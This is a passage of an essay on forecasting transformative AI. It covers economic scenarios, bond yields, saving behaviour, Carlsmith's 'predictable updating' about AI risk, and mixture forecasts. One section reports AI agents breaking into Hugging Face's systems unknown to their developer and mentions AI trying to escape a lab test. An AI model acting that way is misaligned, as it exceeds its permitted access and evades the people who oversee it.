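*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, gives a much higher figure. It models the American economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. AI makes the economy 1.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be if change is modest, and 8.3% larger if change is substantial. In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger and growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

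The model divides work into tasks, some of which AI takes over or speeds up. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. Displaced office workers take time to find other jobs. The extreme choices produce growth of 15%, but Korinek and his colleagues attach no probability to any scenario. An employee of a company that sells AI might be tempted to pick the extreme one, but anyone can redo the calculation with other inputs.

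| | Rapid progress (Karger and colleagues) | Extreme change (Korinek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities in 2030 | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks | Affects cognitive tasks only |
| Use by firms | Each forecaster judges how slow it will be | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| Source of the growth figure | Forecasters' judgement | Calculation from chosen inputs |
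| Annual growth | 3.5% (economists) to about 4% (all experts) | 15% by 2030 |
| Probability | 14% (average economist) | None given |

Karger's scenario has more capable machines than the Anthropic model but much lower growth. It includes robots that can work in any factory, whereas the Anthropic model leaves out rapid advances in robotics. The main difference is that Korinek's team assumed firms would already be using AI for almost half of cognitive work, while Karger's forecasters had to consider regulation, social resistance and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses. Someone could accept both results if they believed that the machines will be ready in 2030 but that firms will take decades to use them.

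Even the 15% is only half of the 30% that counts as explosive growth. The model can't produce explosive growth, because physical tasks hold back research and the model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is therefore likely too low. They also leave out catastrophes, financial crises and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, some of which would slow growth.

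They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and used the median answers as inputs. The result was close to the substantial-change scenario, with the economy 8% larger by 2030 and employment in cognitive jobs 4% lower. In all the scenarios, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so an ordinary-looking economy in 2026 fits the modest scenario and the extreme one about equally well.

### Whether the economists are anchored

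Economists are used to growth rates of 2 or 3%, so they might have started from that figure and adjusted too little. But when Karger's team asked them to explain their forecasts, they gave other reasons. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Firms need time to reorganise, and some economists pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The population is ageing, and wars or trade disputes could also reduce growth. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained growth of 10% or more.

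A simple calculation can test how much bottlenecks explain. In the strictest possible bottleneck, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so doing more of one is useless without doing more of the others. If machines take over a fifth of the work at no cost and all the displaced workers move to the other four-fifths, each remaining task gets 25% more labour. The economy can then produce 25% more of everything.

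That happens to be the economists' own figure. By 2050, growth of 3.5% a year would make the American economy 25% larger than growth of 2.5%. So even with the strictest bottleneck, their forecast corresponds to machines freeing about a fifth of the workforce over 25 years, in a scenario where machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030. With the looser bottleneck that Korinek and colleagues assume, a stripped-down version of their model, with labour as the only input, gives this rule:

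output multiple = 1 / (1 − a)²

Here a is the share of work, measured by what people spend on it, that machines do for free. Output would rise by 25% if machines did about a tenth of the work for free, and would quadruple if they did half.

The calculation rests on important assumptions that favour high growth. Karger's scenario requires the machines only to be as cheap as people, not free, and replacing a worker with an equally expensive robot saves nothing at first. Some displaced workers would also leave the labour force. But machines usually get cheaper once factories can produce them in quantity, and 2050 is twenty years after the scenario begins. Bottlenecks can explain why growth might stay well below 30%, but an economist who forecasts 3.5% also has to believe that firms will adopt the machines very slowly or that the machines will remain expensive.

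That belief is defensible, because factories took about four decades to benefit from electric power, and a similar delay starting in 2030 would last until about 2070. The argument that no rich country has sustained 10% growth is weaker, because the participants were supposed to assume machines that could do most of a country's work, and no country has had those.

Several pieces of evidence count against a simple explanation based on anchoring. AI experts, who presumably think less about official growth forecasts, expected only slightly more growth than economists did. The economists also became much less certain when they considered rapid progress, giving an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would fall between 1% and 7%. Economists' views may also be shifting. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that economists "are starting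 to take seriously" possible disruption to jobs.

An experiment could test how far economists' forecasts reflect anchoring rather than judgement. Before asking about rapid progress, researchers could show half the economists the official 2% forecast and the other half the Anthropic model's 15%. If the two groups' answers differed greatly, the starting number would explain much of the forecast. If both groups still said about 3.5%, their reasons would deserve more credit.

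### What lenders would charge if they expected a transformation

A survey answer costs nothing if it is wrong. Americans once gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2026, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, and nobody who said so had to pay when 2026 came. Investors who lend money for thirty years lose a great deal if they misjudge those years. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore looked for beliefs about AI in interest rates, in a 2023 essay called "AGI and the EMH". (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what investors know. Halperin later worked on the Karger survey too.)

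Their argument starts with how much people value extra money. Someone who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to save, since a pound will matter less then than it does now, and would prefer to borrow. If most people expected to be richer, there would be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend. Economists write this as:

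r = ρ + γg

The real interest rate, r, is the interest rate after inflation. ρ measures impatience, or how much people prefer a benefit this year to the same benefit next year. g is the expected growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spend.

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% implies 31%. Interest on a £200,000 mortgage would be about £6,000 a year in today's money at the lower rate and £62,000 at the higher one, which is more than many households earn. No bank charges anything like that for a mortgage, so lenders evidently aren't counting on explosive growth.

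Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates. If everyone may be dead before a loan falls due, people have less reason to lend and more reason to spend now. A 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the rate. Chow and his colleagues preferred interest rates to share prices as evidence because interest rates should rise whether people expect a boom or extinction. Share prices could move either way, since a boom could raise company profits while higher interest rates reduced what investors would pay for those profits, and extinction would make shares worthless.

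To check the theory, they compared growth with the yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Long-term real interest rates tended to be higher when actual or expected growth was higher, both across countries and over time. They also cited evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, and that either the markets or the people predicting it were wrong.

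Thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% in late 2025. With ρ at 1%, this implies expected growth of about 1.5% a year, slightly below the Congressional Budget Office's projection. The yield was below zero at the end of 2021, but its rise since then is poor evidence of growing excitement about AI, because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation and the government was borrowing heavily.

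### How much belief in transformation could bond prices hide?

The comparison between 3% and 31% assumes that investors are certain about future growth. An investor who thinks a transformation is only possible would ask for a return much lower than 31%. Given the values above, a bond that pays £100 in today's money in thirty years is worth about £41 now if 2% growth is certain. If 30% growth is certain, the bond is worth about 3p, because £100 would mean almost nothing to someone so rich.

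Suppose investors see a 30% chance of explosive growth and a 70% chance of ordinary growth. They should pay about 70% of £41, or £28.70. At that price the bond yields about 4.25% a year, compared with 3% if they had ruled out explosive growth. If they see only a 10% chance of explosive growth, it yields about 3.4%. Both yields are far below 31% because the bond, though nearly worthless under explosive growth, would still be worth about £41 under ordinary growth.

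The same reasoning applies to extinction. Portfolio reports that the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Even if that whole 10% were a chance of extinction within thirty years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the yield on a thirty-year bond. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years, however, would add about 7 points to the yield on a ten-year bond, which would be hard to miss.

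Nobody can observe impatience (ρ) directly, and a small change in it can cancel out a large change in credence. If ordinary growth is 1.7% and ρ is 1%, bonds should yield about 2.7% even if investors see no chance of transformation. A yield of 2.5% is already below that, so it gives no sign that they expect one. If ρ is zero, bonds should yield 1.7% without a transformation, and the extra 0.8 points could reflect a credence of about 21%. Real yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a transformation soon, but much weaker evidence against an estimate like the 35-year-old's, which is 30% by 2060.

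Other objections concern the theory. The g in the formula is the growth that lenders expect in their own spending, which may differ greatly from the economy's growth. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs and a few owners to keep the gains have good reason to save more now, and their saving would push interest rates down. If AI creates things that people badly want, such as many more years of healthy life, the value of extra money to them might also fall more slowly as they get richer than γ = 1 implies.

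Investors may also have failed to think about the question. Anyone who noticed their mistake could try to profit by betting that long-term bonds would fall, but the bet might lose money for fifteen years before other investors changed their minds, and few fund managers would keep their jobs that long. Someone who expects extinction can't collect winnings afterwards, so they can gain only by borrowing and spending beforehand. Prices could therefore stay wrong for years even if a few well-informed people thought they were wrong.

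Klement mentions Federal Reserve officials who have claimed that productivity gains from AI would justify cutting interest rates. They mean the short-term rate that the central bank sets to control inflation. If firms can produce more with the same workers, prices may rise more slowly. Short-term rates could therefore fall for a few years while higher expected growth pushed up yields on thirty-year bonds.

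### Bond yields after new AI models

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so it helps to check whether rates change when news about AI arrives. In their 2025 working paper "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, long-term yields should have risen.

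On average, yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and company bonds. The falls were large enough to matter economically, were greatest for long-term bonds and lasted for weeks. Using a standard model of how investors price assets, Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as a sign that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or a world of plenty, were less likely.

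Prices respond only to news that investors did not expect. If investors expected an astonishing model and got a merely good one, yields could fall even though the model was better than any before it. The study covers only two years of releases, and other economic news can move bonds over several weeks. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that investors became more convinced of a coming transformation with each new model.

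### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Households faced a similar decision during the Cold War, when many people thought that a nuclear war might kill them before they could spend their savings. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod compared private saving in the United States with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it thinks the world is closer to catastrophe. Saving tended to be lower when the clock was closer to midnight.

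A 1990 paper found that private saving rates tended to be about four percentage points lower in countries where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten points higher. This difference seems too large for fear alone to explain. If only those extra people had changed their behaviour, each would have had to cut their saving by an amount equal to 40% of their income, and hardly anyone saves that much. Countries that differed in their fear of war probably also differed in other ways that affect saving, such as their pension systems.

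In 1993, Bruce Russett and Slemrod used a survey of individual Americans and found that those whose fear of nuclear war had faded tended to report saving more. People's own explanations of why they save may be unreliable, but this evidence avoids the problem of comparing whole countries. The study and the earlier papers together make it plausible that a widely shared fear of catastrophe can change how much people save. Nuclear war was much easier to imagine than a world in which machines do most work, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

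So far, most of the best-known people who have changed their plans because of AI work on its dangers. Nate Soares is not the only one who has stopped saving for retirement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around. *Forbes* reported the same year that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at Hendrycks's centre.

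Family plans can change in less drastic ways. Julia Wise, who works in the effective altruism movement and has young children, wrote in a 2024 essay, "Raising children on the eve of AI", that the prospect of transformative AI made her wonder whether to raise them differently. A parent can respond by caring a little less about exam results and a little more about a happy childhood. Surveys of household finances would not pick up that change.

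These cases don't show how common such decisions are, because journalists look for unusual people and don't report on those who keep paying into a pension. But the cases do show that some people who think radical change is very likely act on that belief, even though they will be materially worse off if they are wrong.

The 35-year-old's 30% credence supports a smaller change. Suppose this person earns £3,000 a month after tax and would save £500 if an ordinary retirement were certain, but savings would be useless in a transformed world, because either everything was abundant or nobody was alive. If extra money loses its value at the rate γ = 1 implies, the best monthly saving falls to about £370. Stopping saving altogether would make sense only for someone who was almost certain of the transformation or had another income to retire on. If the transformation might take away wages but leave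 prices much as they are, even the cut to £370 could be a mistake.

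## Believing an argument without feeling it

In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", Joe Carlsmith recalls that the danger from AI didn't feel real to him even after he had found the arguments strong enough to take seriously and gone to work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. When he first heard about the danger in 2013, from a man at the institute, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Once he worked there, he asked someone in the office kitchen how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the person suggested "whirling knives". He could more easily picture nuclear war, as burning cities, or a plague, as sores and body bags.

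He writes that he accepted the argument intellectually but still felt that life would stay normal. The 35-year-old who gives a 30% chance to machines doing most human work by 2060 may have the same gap, although some expectation of normality is correct in this case. Feeling that 2060 will probably be ordinary is consistent with a 30% credence, but feeling certain of it is not.

Carlsmith at first took the gap as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He still thinks people should stop and wonder when they don't feel or act as though they believe what they say, and should be wary of anyone who tells them to ignore their gut. But he now gives his own gut feelings about AI less weight.

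### War, death and a Valentine's Day party

People can believe an argument without feeling it, much as young men can when they go off to war. Some expect glory and are mistaken, but others would have said beforehand, sincerely, that the trenches would be miserable and that they would probably see friends die, yet they didn't feel it until they got there. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a related point to Carlsmith, saying that "abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world". Her example was the Second World War, which was abstract in 1935 only because it hadn't happened yet.

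The example is a little unfair, because everyone now knows this war came. People in 1935 could also have feared wars that never broke out, and those would have felt just as abstract.

Carlsmith's other comparison, with a person's own death, avoids this problem. Everyone knows they will die, but a patient who sees the scans and hears an estimate in months often seems to learn it again. Carlsmith concludes that a gut feeling that one will never die is hardly evidence of immortality. A feeling is evidence only if it would probably be different had the facts been different, and mortal people have this feeling all the time. The 35-year-old's calm about 2060 is hardly evidence either, with a Bayes factor close to 1, because the early years of a transformation would probably feel ordinary too.

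Carlsmith also noticed his gut reactions to things he had already predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but was still surprised when he tried the latest ones. In April 2023 he saw a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such characters were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. A colleague suggested calling this "noticing your non-confusion", meaning that you discover you had the information all along and hadn't used it.

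### How far a credence can expect to rise

Conservation of expected evidence lets us use this discovery as a test. Under this rule, a person's current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they might hold later.

People can still predict which way their credence will move. Carlsmith's example is someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper with the result. This person's credence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. The average is still 99%, because the unlikely fall is much larger than the likely rise.

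The rule also limits how much more confident anyone can expect to become. Let p be a person's credence now, and let q be the chance that it will later be at least x times as high. A credence can't be negative, so the average of the later credences is at least q × xp. By the rule, that average equals p, so:

q × xp ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

The same limit applies to the chance that the credence will *ever* get that high. If the person stopped looking at evidence the first time it did, the average of their possible final credences would still have to equal p.

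The 35-year-old should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 60%, and at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 90%. The limit is strictest for tiny credences. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should see at most a 0.01% chance of evidence ever raising it to 0.2%. A pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should likewise see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

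The same check works for people who are waiting for a particular sign before they worry. Suppose someone won't take AI risk seriously until a leading scientific journal publishes the argument, and would then give catastrophe a 1% chance. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, they should already give catastrophe at least a 0.1% chance.

### A "scary smart" model

Carlsmith's main example uses GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in catastrophe should now be:

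0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But GPT-6 is far away and the person feels no alarm, so they guess that a scary smart model would raise their estimate only to 20%. The calculation then gives:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

If they would in fact react to the model with 50% credence, they have an 80% chance of going from 18% to 50%. The rule allows at most a 36% chance of that increase.

The mistake could cost them money. Suppose they agree today to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. (Carlsmith asks readers to ignore the problem of collecting.) They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, so the deal looks good. But when the model arrives, they value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

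Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the advanced, goal-directed systems that might cause one. If all the danger comes from such systems, the chance of catastrophe once they exist is 5/65, or about 8%. These numbers implied that he would be about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe even when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

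The 35-year-old can break down the 30% in the same way. Suppose it comes from a 60% chance that AGI exists by 2060 and a 50% chance that it then does most human work by that date. They can ask whether the second figure would still be 50% after a year of watching AGI do a colleague's job. If it would be 80%, their credence today should be 48%. The test can also lower the estimate. If they would mostly learn how slowly employers change, and the second figure would be 25%, their credence today should be 15%.

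### Getting more worried for good reasons

People who think a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to worry less as evidence comes in. Carlsmith asks sceptics whether they do expect this, or secretly expect to become more worried. But he uses examples from Grace to describe how a sceptic can expect to worry more for a while without contradicting themselves.

Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after the first mile will say so. There is an 80% chance that they will pass that point without seeing a sign, and their estimated chance of dying will then rise to 10%. So they can predict that they will probably become more worried about something that probably won't happen. Similarly, the chance of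 having a car accident today rises slightly as a planned drive approaches and nobody cancels it.

If a danger exists only when AGI does, and AGI has a 65% chance of arriving, its arrival would multiply the probability of that danger by only 1/0.65, or about 1.5. That would have raised Carlsmith's original estimate from 5% to about 8%, so it can't explain why his estimate more than doubled.

The example also works only if nobody can hear how big the waterfall is until they are close. Carlsmith thinks this is only partly true of AI, since researchers should find some clues in advance about whether they can control it. He recalls overhearing a worried person in 2018 who would let experimental evidence increase their concern, but would let only theoretical arguments reduce it. That breaks the rule, because if a bad result would raise someone's estimate of the risk, a good one has to lower it.

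### Whether to trust fear at close range

A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate now, because the fear will give them no new information. Conservation of expected evidence applies only to credences a person expects to reach by reasoning well, so anyone who uses Carlsmith's test must first decide whether their future alarm would be reasonable.

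Carlsmith calls this a judgement call. He tends to trust his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he promises to trust it equally if it turns out to be less afraid. He also thinks that being close to something helps people grasp what it means. His example is a soldier on the ground, who knows what a casualty is in a way that a journalist with the correct number of casualties may not.

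This comparison partly works against him, because a probability is more like the journalist's number. Someone who spent a day with an extremely capable machine would learn a lot about what it could do, and would probably find the idea of a catastrophe more vivid, but would learn much less about whether its makers could keep control of it.

People can also be too calm once a change arrives. Carlsmith suspects that when a machine does something they once expected to find frightening, they notice that they still have the same socks and the same back pain, and decide that this can't be what they were afraid of. People get used to things quickly, as Twitter users did with strange weather. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Hampson's 2026 profile of the Canadian computer scientist, Bengio fears that change will come gradually "and we get used to it". But some of this calm is justified. Carlsmith points out that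 machines winning at chess revealed less about AI in general than people had expected.

The test also needs numbers, which people are bad at producing. Carlsmith imagines someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, they should have given such a rise at most a one-in-ten-billion chance, but they have only named two numbers they can't tell apart. Carlsmith therefore warns against sticking to an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone who once said 0.00002% and now finds 20% reasonable should say "oops" and switch to the new estimate.

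His worry varies from day to day, and he says many other people's does too. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. Under the rule, a credence is unlikely to keep swinging for long. The chance of rising from 20% to 30% is at most two-thirds, and the chance of falling back is at most seven-eighths, so the chance of ten such round trips is less than half a percent. Someone whose estimate goes up and down every week is mostly recording moods, and the average of those estimates is probably closer to what they believe.

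Some people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe may only reflect a feeling, in which case they have no separate, reasoned estimate to compare with that feeling. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10% to 20%, and according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he said that anybody who gives such estimates is making a wild guess and reporting a "gut feeling".

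### A failure to fill in the details

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay on a Substack blog, accepts that Carlsmith made a mistake but disagrees about its cause. It argues that he went wrong mainly because he had never pictured the future he was forecasting in enough detail, and that his inconsistent probabilities followed from this. The essay suggests writing out what would happen if the arguments were right, and tries this with two stories. In one, AI systems work as assistants, programmers and traders in an otherwise familiar economy. In the other, firms hand control to AI managers in small, sensible steps until people have no influence left.

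This diagnosis fits both Carlsmith's trouble with the whirling knives and the experiment on the invented illness. But in that experiment, picturing the illness could also raise students' estimates without telling them anything new, so writing only the catastrophic story could close the gap between belief and feeling by making the belief less accurate. Writing both stories is safer, although the author admits not knowing how plausible the second one is.

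### What it cost one student

Carlsmith briefly warns that making a catastrophe vivid can harm people's mental health. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such a case. About six months before writing it, its author, a university student, began to feel, as well as believe, that death was certain and that advanced AI might cause it early.

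The student became depressed, thought less clearly and lost most of the motivation to work. They put off exams, expected a lower degree result and ran their university's effective altruism group badly. They also became more concerned with protecting themselves and less with helping others. They examined their beliefs about AI much more closely and ended up with somewhat better ones, but they didn't think this was worth the harm.

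The student said other people might fare better, because the student had a history of obsessive rumination and was facing other difficulties at the time. The student had also always been good at acting on beliefs they didn't feel, so they had little to gain from feeling this one. Carlsmith replied that whether such a belief is true and how to live with it are separate questions, and that both deserve attention.

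The student's experience weakens one argument for closing the gap between belief and feeling, which is that people won't act until they feel something. Some people will set up a monthly payment into a retirement account after reading a table of figures, without vividly imagining old age.

### Worry that rose and worry that fell

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, posted that September, is by someone who already worked for an AI safety organisation. The author had found the case for catastrophic AI risk intellectually convincing in 2022 but had not felt it or done much about it. Later they put the probability of catastrophe at 5% to 15%, largely on the basis of emotion, and privately assumed it would never happen because nothing like it ever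 had. After the break-in, they felt frightened but also clearer, because their feelings no longer contradicted the argument. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes a physical reaction, an evening spent curled up after hearing the news.

The first author's change of mind differs from Carlsmith's because Carlsmith had already predicted, on an intellectual level, the things that moved him. The first author had scoffed at the idea that an AI system might try to escape during a laboratory test, so an incident much like that was evidence against their view. It is harder to say how strong that evidence was. The incident bears directly on whether AI agents will break rules and whether companies will notice, but only indirectly on whether AI agents could ever defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

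The writer of *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) had published an estimate of 3.38% about a year earlier. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) That is a rise of more than five times, to which the writer should have given a chance of at most 19%. But most of it came from correcting a mistake. The writer first works through eleven claims that could each prevent a catastrophe, which gave 37.5% the first time and 42.22% the second. In the earlier article, they had then cut the result by more than a factor of ten to allow for their own biases and for other people's opinions. They now think the method was wrong, and instead give 60% of the weight to superforecasters' median estimate of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050:

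0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new method would have turned the old 37.5% into about 15.5%, so roughly 12 of the 14 percentage points come from the change of method and only 2 from a year of news about AI. The writer admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight they say they used before, the answer would be about 9%, so the decimal places tell us very little.

Other people have become less worried. In the 2025 post *My AI vibes are shifting*, Young reports that his estimate fell from about 5% to 1%. He thought that general AI looked further off, that revenue was spreading across many companies, which would make them easier to govern, and that the public was coming to dislike AI. He also listed reasons for more concern, including rivalry between the United States and China. A reader objected that it wasn't clear how the list added up to a fall of that size,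 and Young had said he wrote the post in about half an hour. Still, a fall like his is less surprising than the reverse, because under the rule someone at 5% can have up to a 96% chance of falling to 1% at some point, while someone at 1% has at most a 20% chance of rising to 5%.

Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that he once felt "desperate" but has become more optimistic "by a big margin". His non-profit, LawZero, is designing AI that would make truthful predictions without goals of its own, and he is now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals.

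He can therefore give a reason for his relief, but he also has a personal stake in it because he proposed the solution. In the same interview, he said that researchers avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, as he had done until he began to think about his children's future. The same tendency could affect how hopeful researchers are about their own work. He admits that few others who worry about catastrophic risks share his confidence.

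### What personal accounts can show

These accounts show that some people accept an argument for years without feeling it, and that some of them then react strongly to an event they had predicted. Strong feelings can also come and go while the person remains convinced that the danger deserves serious attention.

We can't tell from these accounts how common these reactions are. Nearly all the writers work on AI or belong to communities that discuss its dangers, and people who felt nothing have little reason to write about it. Suppose an incident makes 100 members of a forum more worried and another 100 less worried. If one in ten of the first group and one in fifty of the second write a post, readers will see ten posts about rising fear and two about falling fear, even though the average level of worry hasn't changed.

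The strength of a feeling also doesn't show who is right. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could end humanity, urged his colleagues to consider what the next few years "will actually feel like". A journalist quoted in Fortune (2026) complained that he had revealed nothing about AI companies that wasn't already public. Coxon's departure is some evidence of what a well-informed person believes, but readers moved by his post gained no new facts for their forecasts.

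The calm of people outside these communities proves just as little. *Alone again*, a 2026 forum post, describes looking out of a window in alarm and seeing people walking around and students starting a new semester as normal. The post argues that most people respond to each other more than to evidence, as the students in the smoke-filled room did. People who spend their days among alarmed colleagues could be doing the same.

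Reported feelings may also be inaccurate. The BBC reported in a 2023 headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio denied in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had ever said this. People misremember their own expectations too. In a 1975 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, students estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, the students tended to remember their estimates as higher than they had been for outcomes they believed had happened.

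Carlsmith may be misremembering in the same way when he recalls having expected the AI characters and their party. If so, his surprise was more reasonable than he thinks. His 5% and 65% estimates don't depend on his memory, because he published them in 2021.

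## Ways to keep both expectations in a forecast or a plan

Carlsmith could find the mistake in his own estimates because he had written two of them down, whereas someone who says only that a transformation is "quite possible" has no estimate to check. Forecasters and planners have several methods for recording and using both expectations, though researchers have tested only some of them.

### One forecast with two parts

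Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance to growth of 2% a year and a 15% chance to growth of 10%. Statisticians call a forecast like this a mixture. After 24 years, the economy would be 1.6 times its present size with slow growth and 9.8 times with fast growth.

As in the earlier example with growth of 2% and 30%, the median leaves out the less likely view. It is 1.6 here, would still be 1.6 if the forecaster gave fast growth a 49% chance, and would jump to 9.8 at 51%. The mean is:

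0.85 × 1.6 + 0.15 × 9.8 ≈ 2.8

That corresponds to growth of about 4.5% a year. Averaging the two growth rates first gives 3.2% a year and an economy 2.1 times as large, so two people can both report "the average" of this forecast and give different numbers.

A range can also hide the second view. If it leaves out the highest and lowest fifths of the probability, it includes only 1.6. If it leaves out a tenth at each end, it runs from 1.6 to 9.8, but readers may assume that the most likely figure is somewhere in the middle. Reporting each outcome with its own probability is clearer, here an 85% chance of about 1.6 times and a 15% chance of about 9.8 times. A full forecast would also allow for some spread around each figure.

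A mixture is different from a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, discusses why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. A mixture doesn't require a middle ground, because the forecaster works out what follows from each view separately and then weights the results:

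P(E) = P(V) × P(E | V) + P(not V) × P(E | not V)

Suppose an economist is 85% sure of the continuity view. If it is right, the chance that the economy at least triples in 24 years is 1%, and if it is wrong, the chance is 90%. The overall chance is then about 14% (0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 90%). An economist who forgets to allow for being wrong will report 1%, which is the chance only if the continuity view is right.

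Philip Tetlock studied political experts for his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Few of them spontaneously considered what would happen if their own understanding of the world was wrong, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested a simple form of mixing. They asked people to guess the dates of historical events, then to assume that their first guess was wrong and guess again. Averaging the two guesses tended to bring people closer to the right date. This is encouraging, but guessing historical dates is very different from forecasting growth in 2050.

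### Naming the signposts in advance

A mixture needs revising as evidence comes in. One way to prepare is to make conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The 35-year-old can choose some signposts, meaning events that should become clear within one to three years, and write down how likely each would be under each view. If p is the present credence in transformation, a is the chance of the event if transformation is coming and b is the chance if it isn't, the credence after the event is:

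pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The table starts from the 35-year-old's 30% credence. The chances in its second and third columns are invented.

| Signpost | Chance if transformation is coming | Chance if it isn't | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on nearly all of today's standard tests by the end of 2028 | 95% | 85% | 32% | 13% |
| AI can reliably book travel and file taxes on ordinary websites by the end of 2029 | 70% | 40% | 43% | 18% |
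| US output per hour grows by more than 4% a year from 2027 to 2029 | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

In each row, the two possible new credences, weighted by their probabilities, average 30%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. High test scores barely raise the credence because they are likely under both views. A productivity boom would nearly settle the matter, but on these figures it has only a 7% chance of happening, and its absence lowers the credence by only four points.

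People with opposing views have had trouble finding signposts. In July 2025, Kapoor, an *AI 2027* co-author and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. That November, Carlini and authors from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

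Both sides expected AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years. They also thought early 2029 would probably look much like the present, with people still doing most jobs. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

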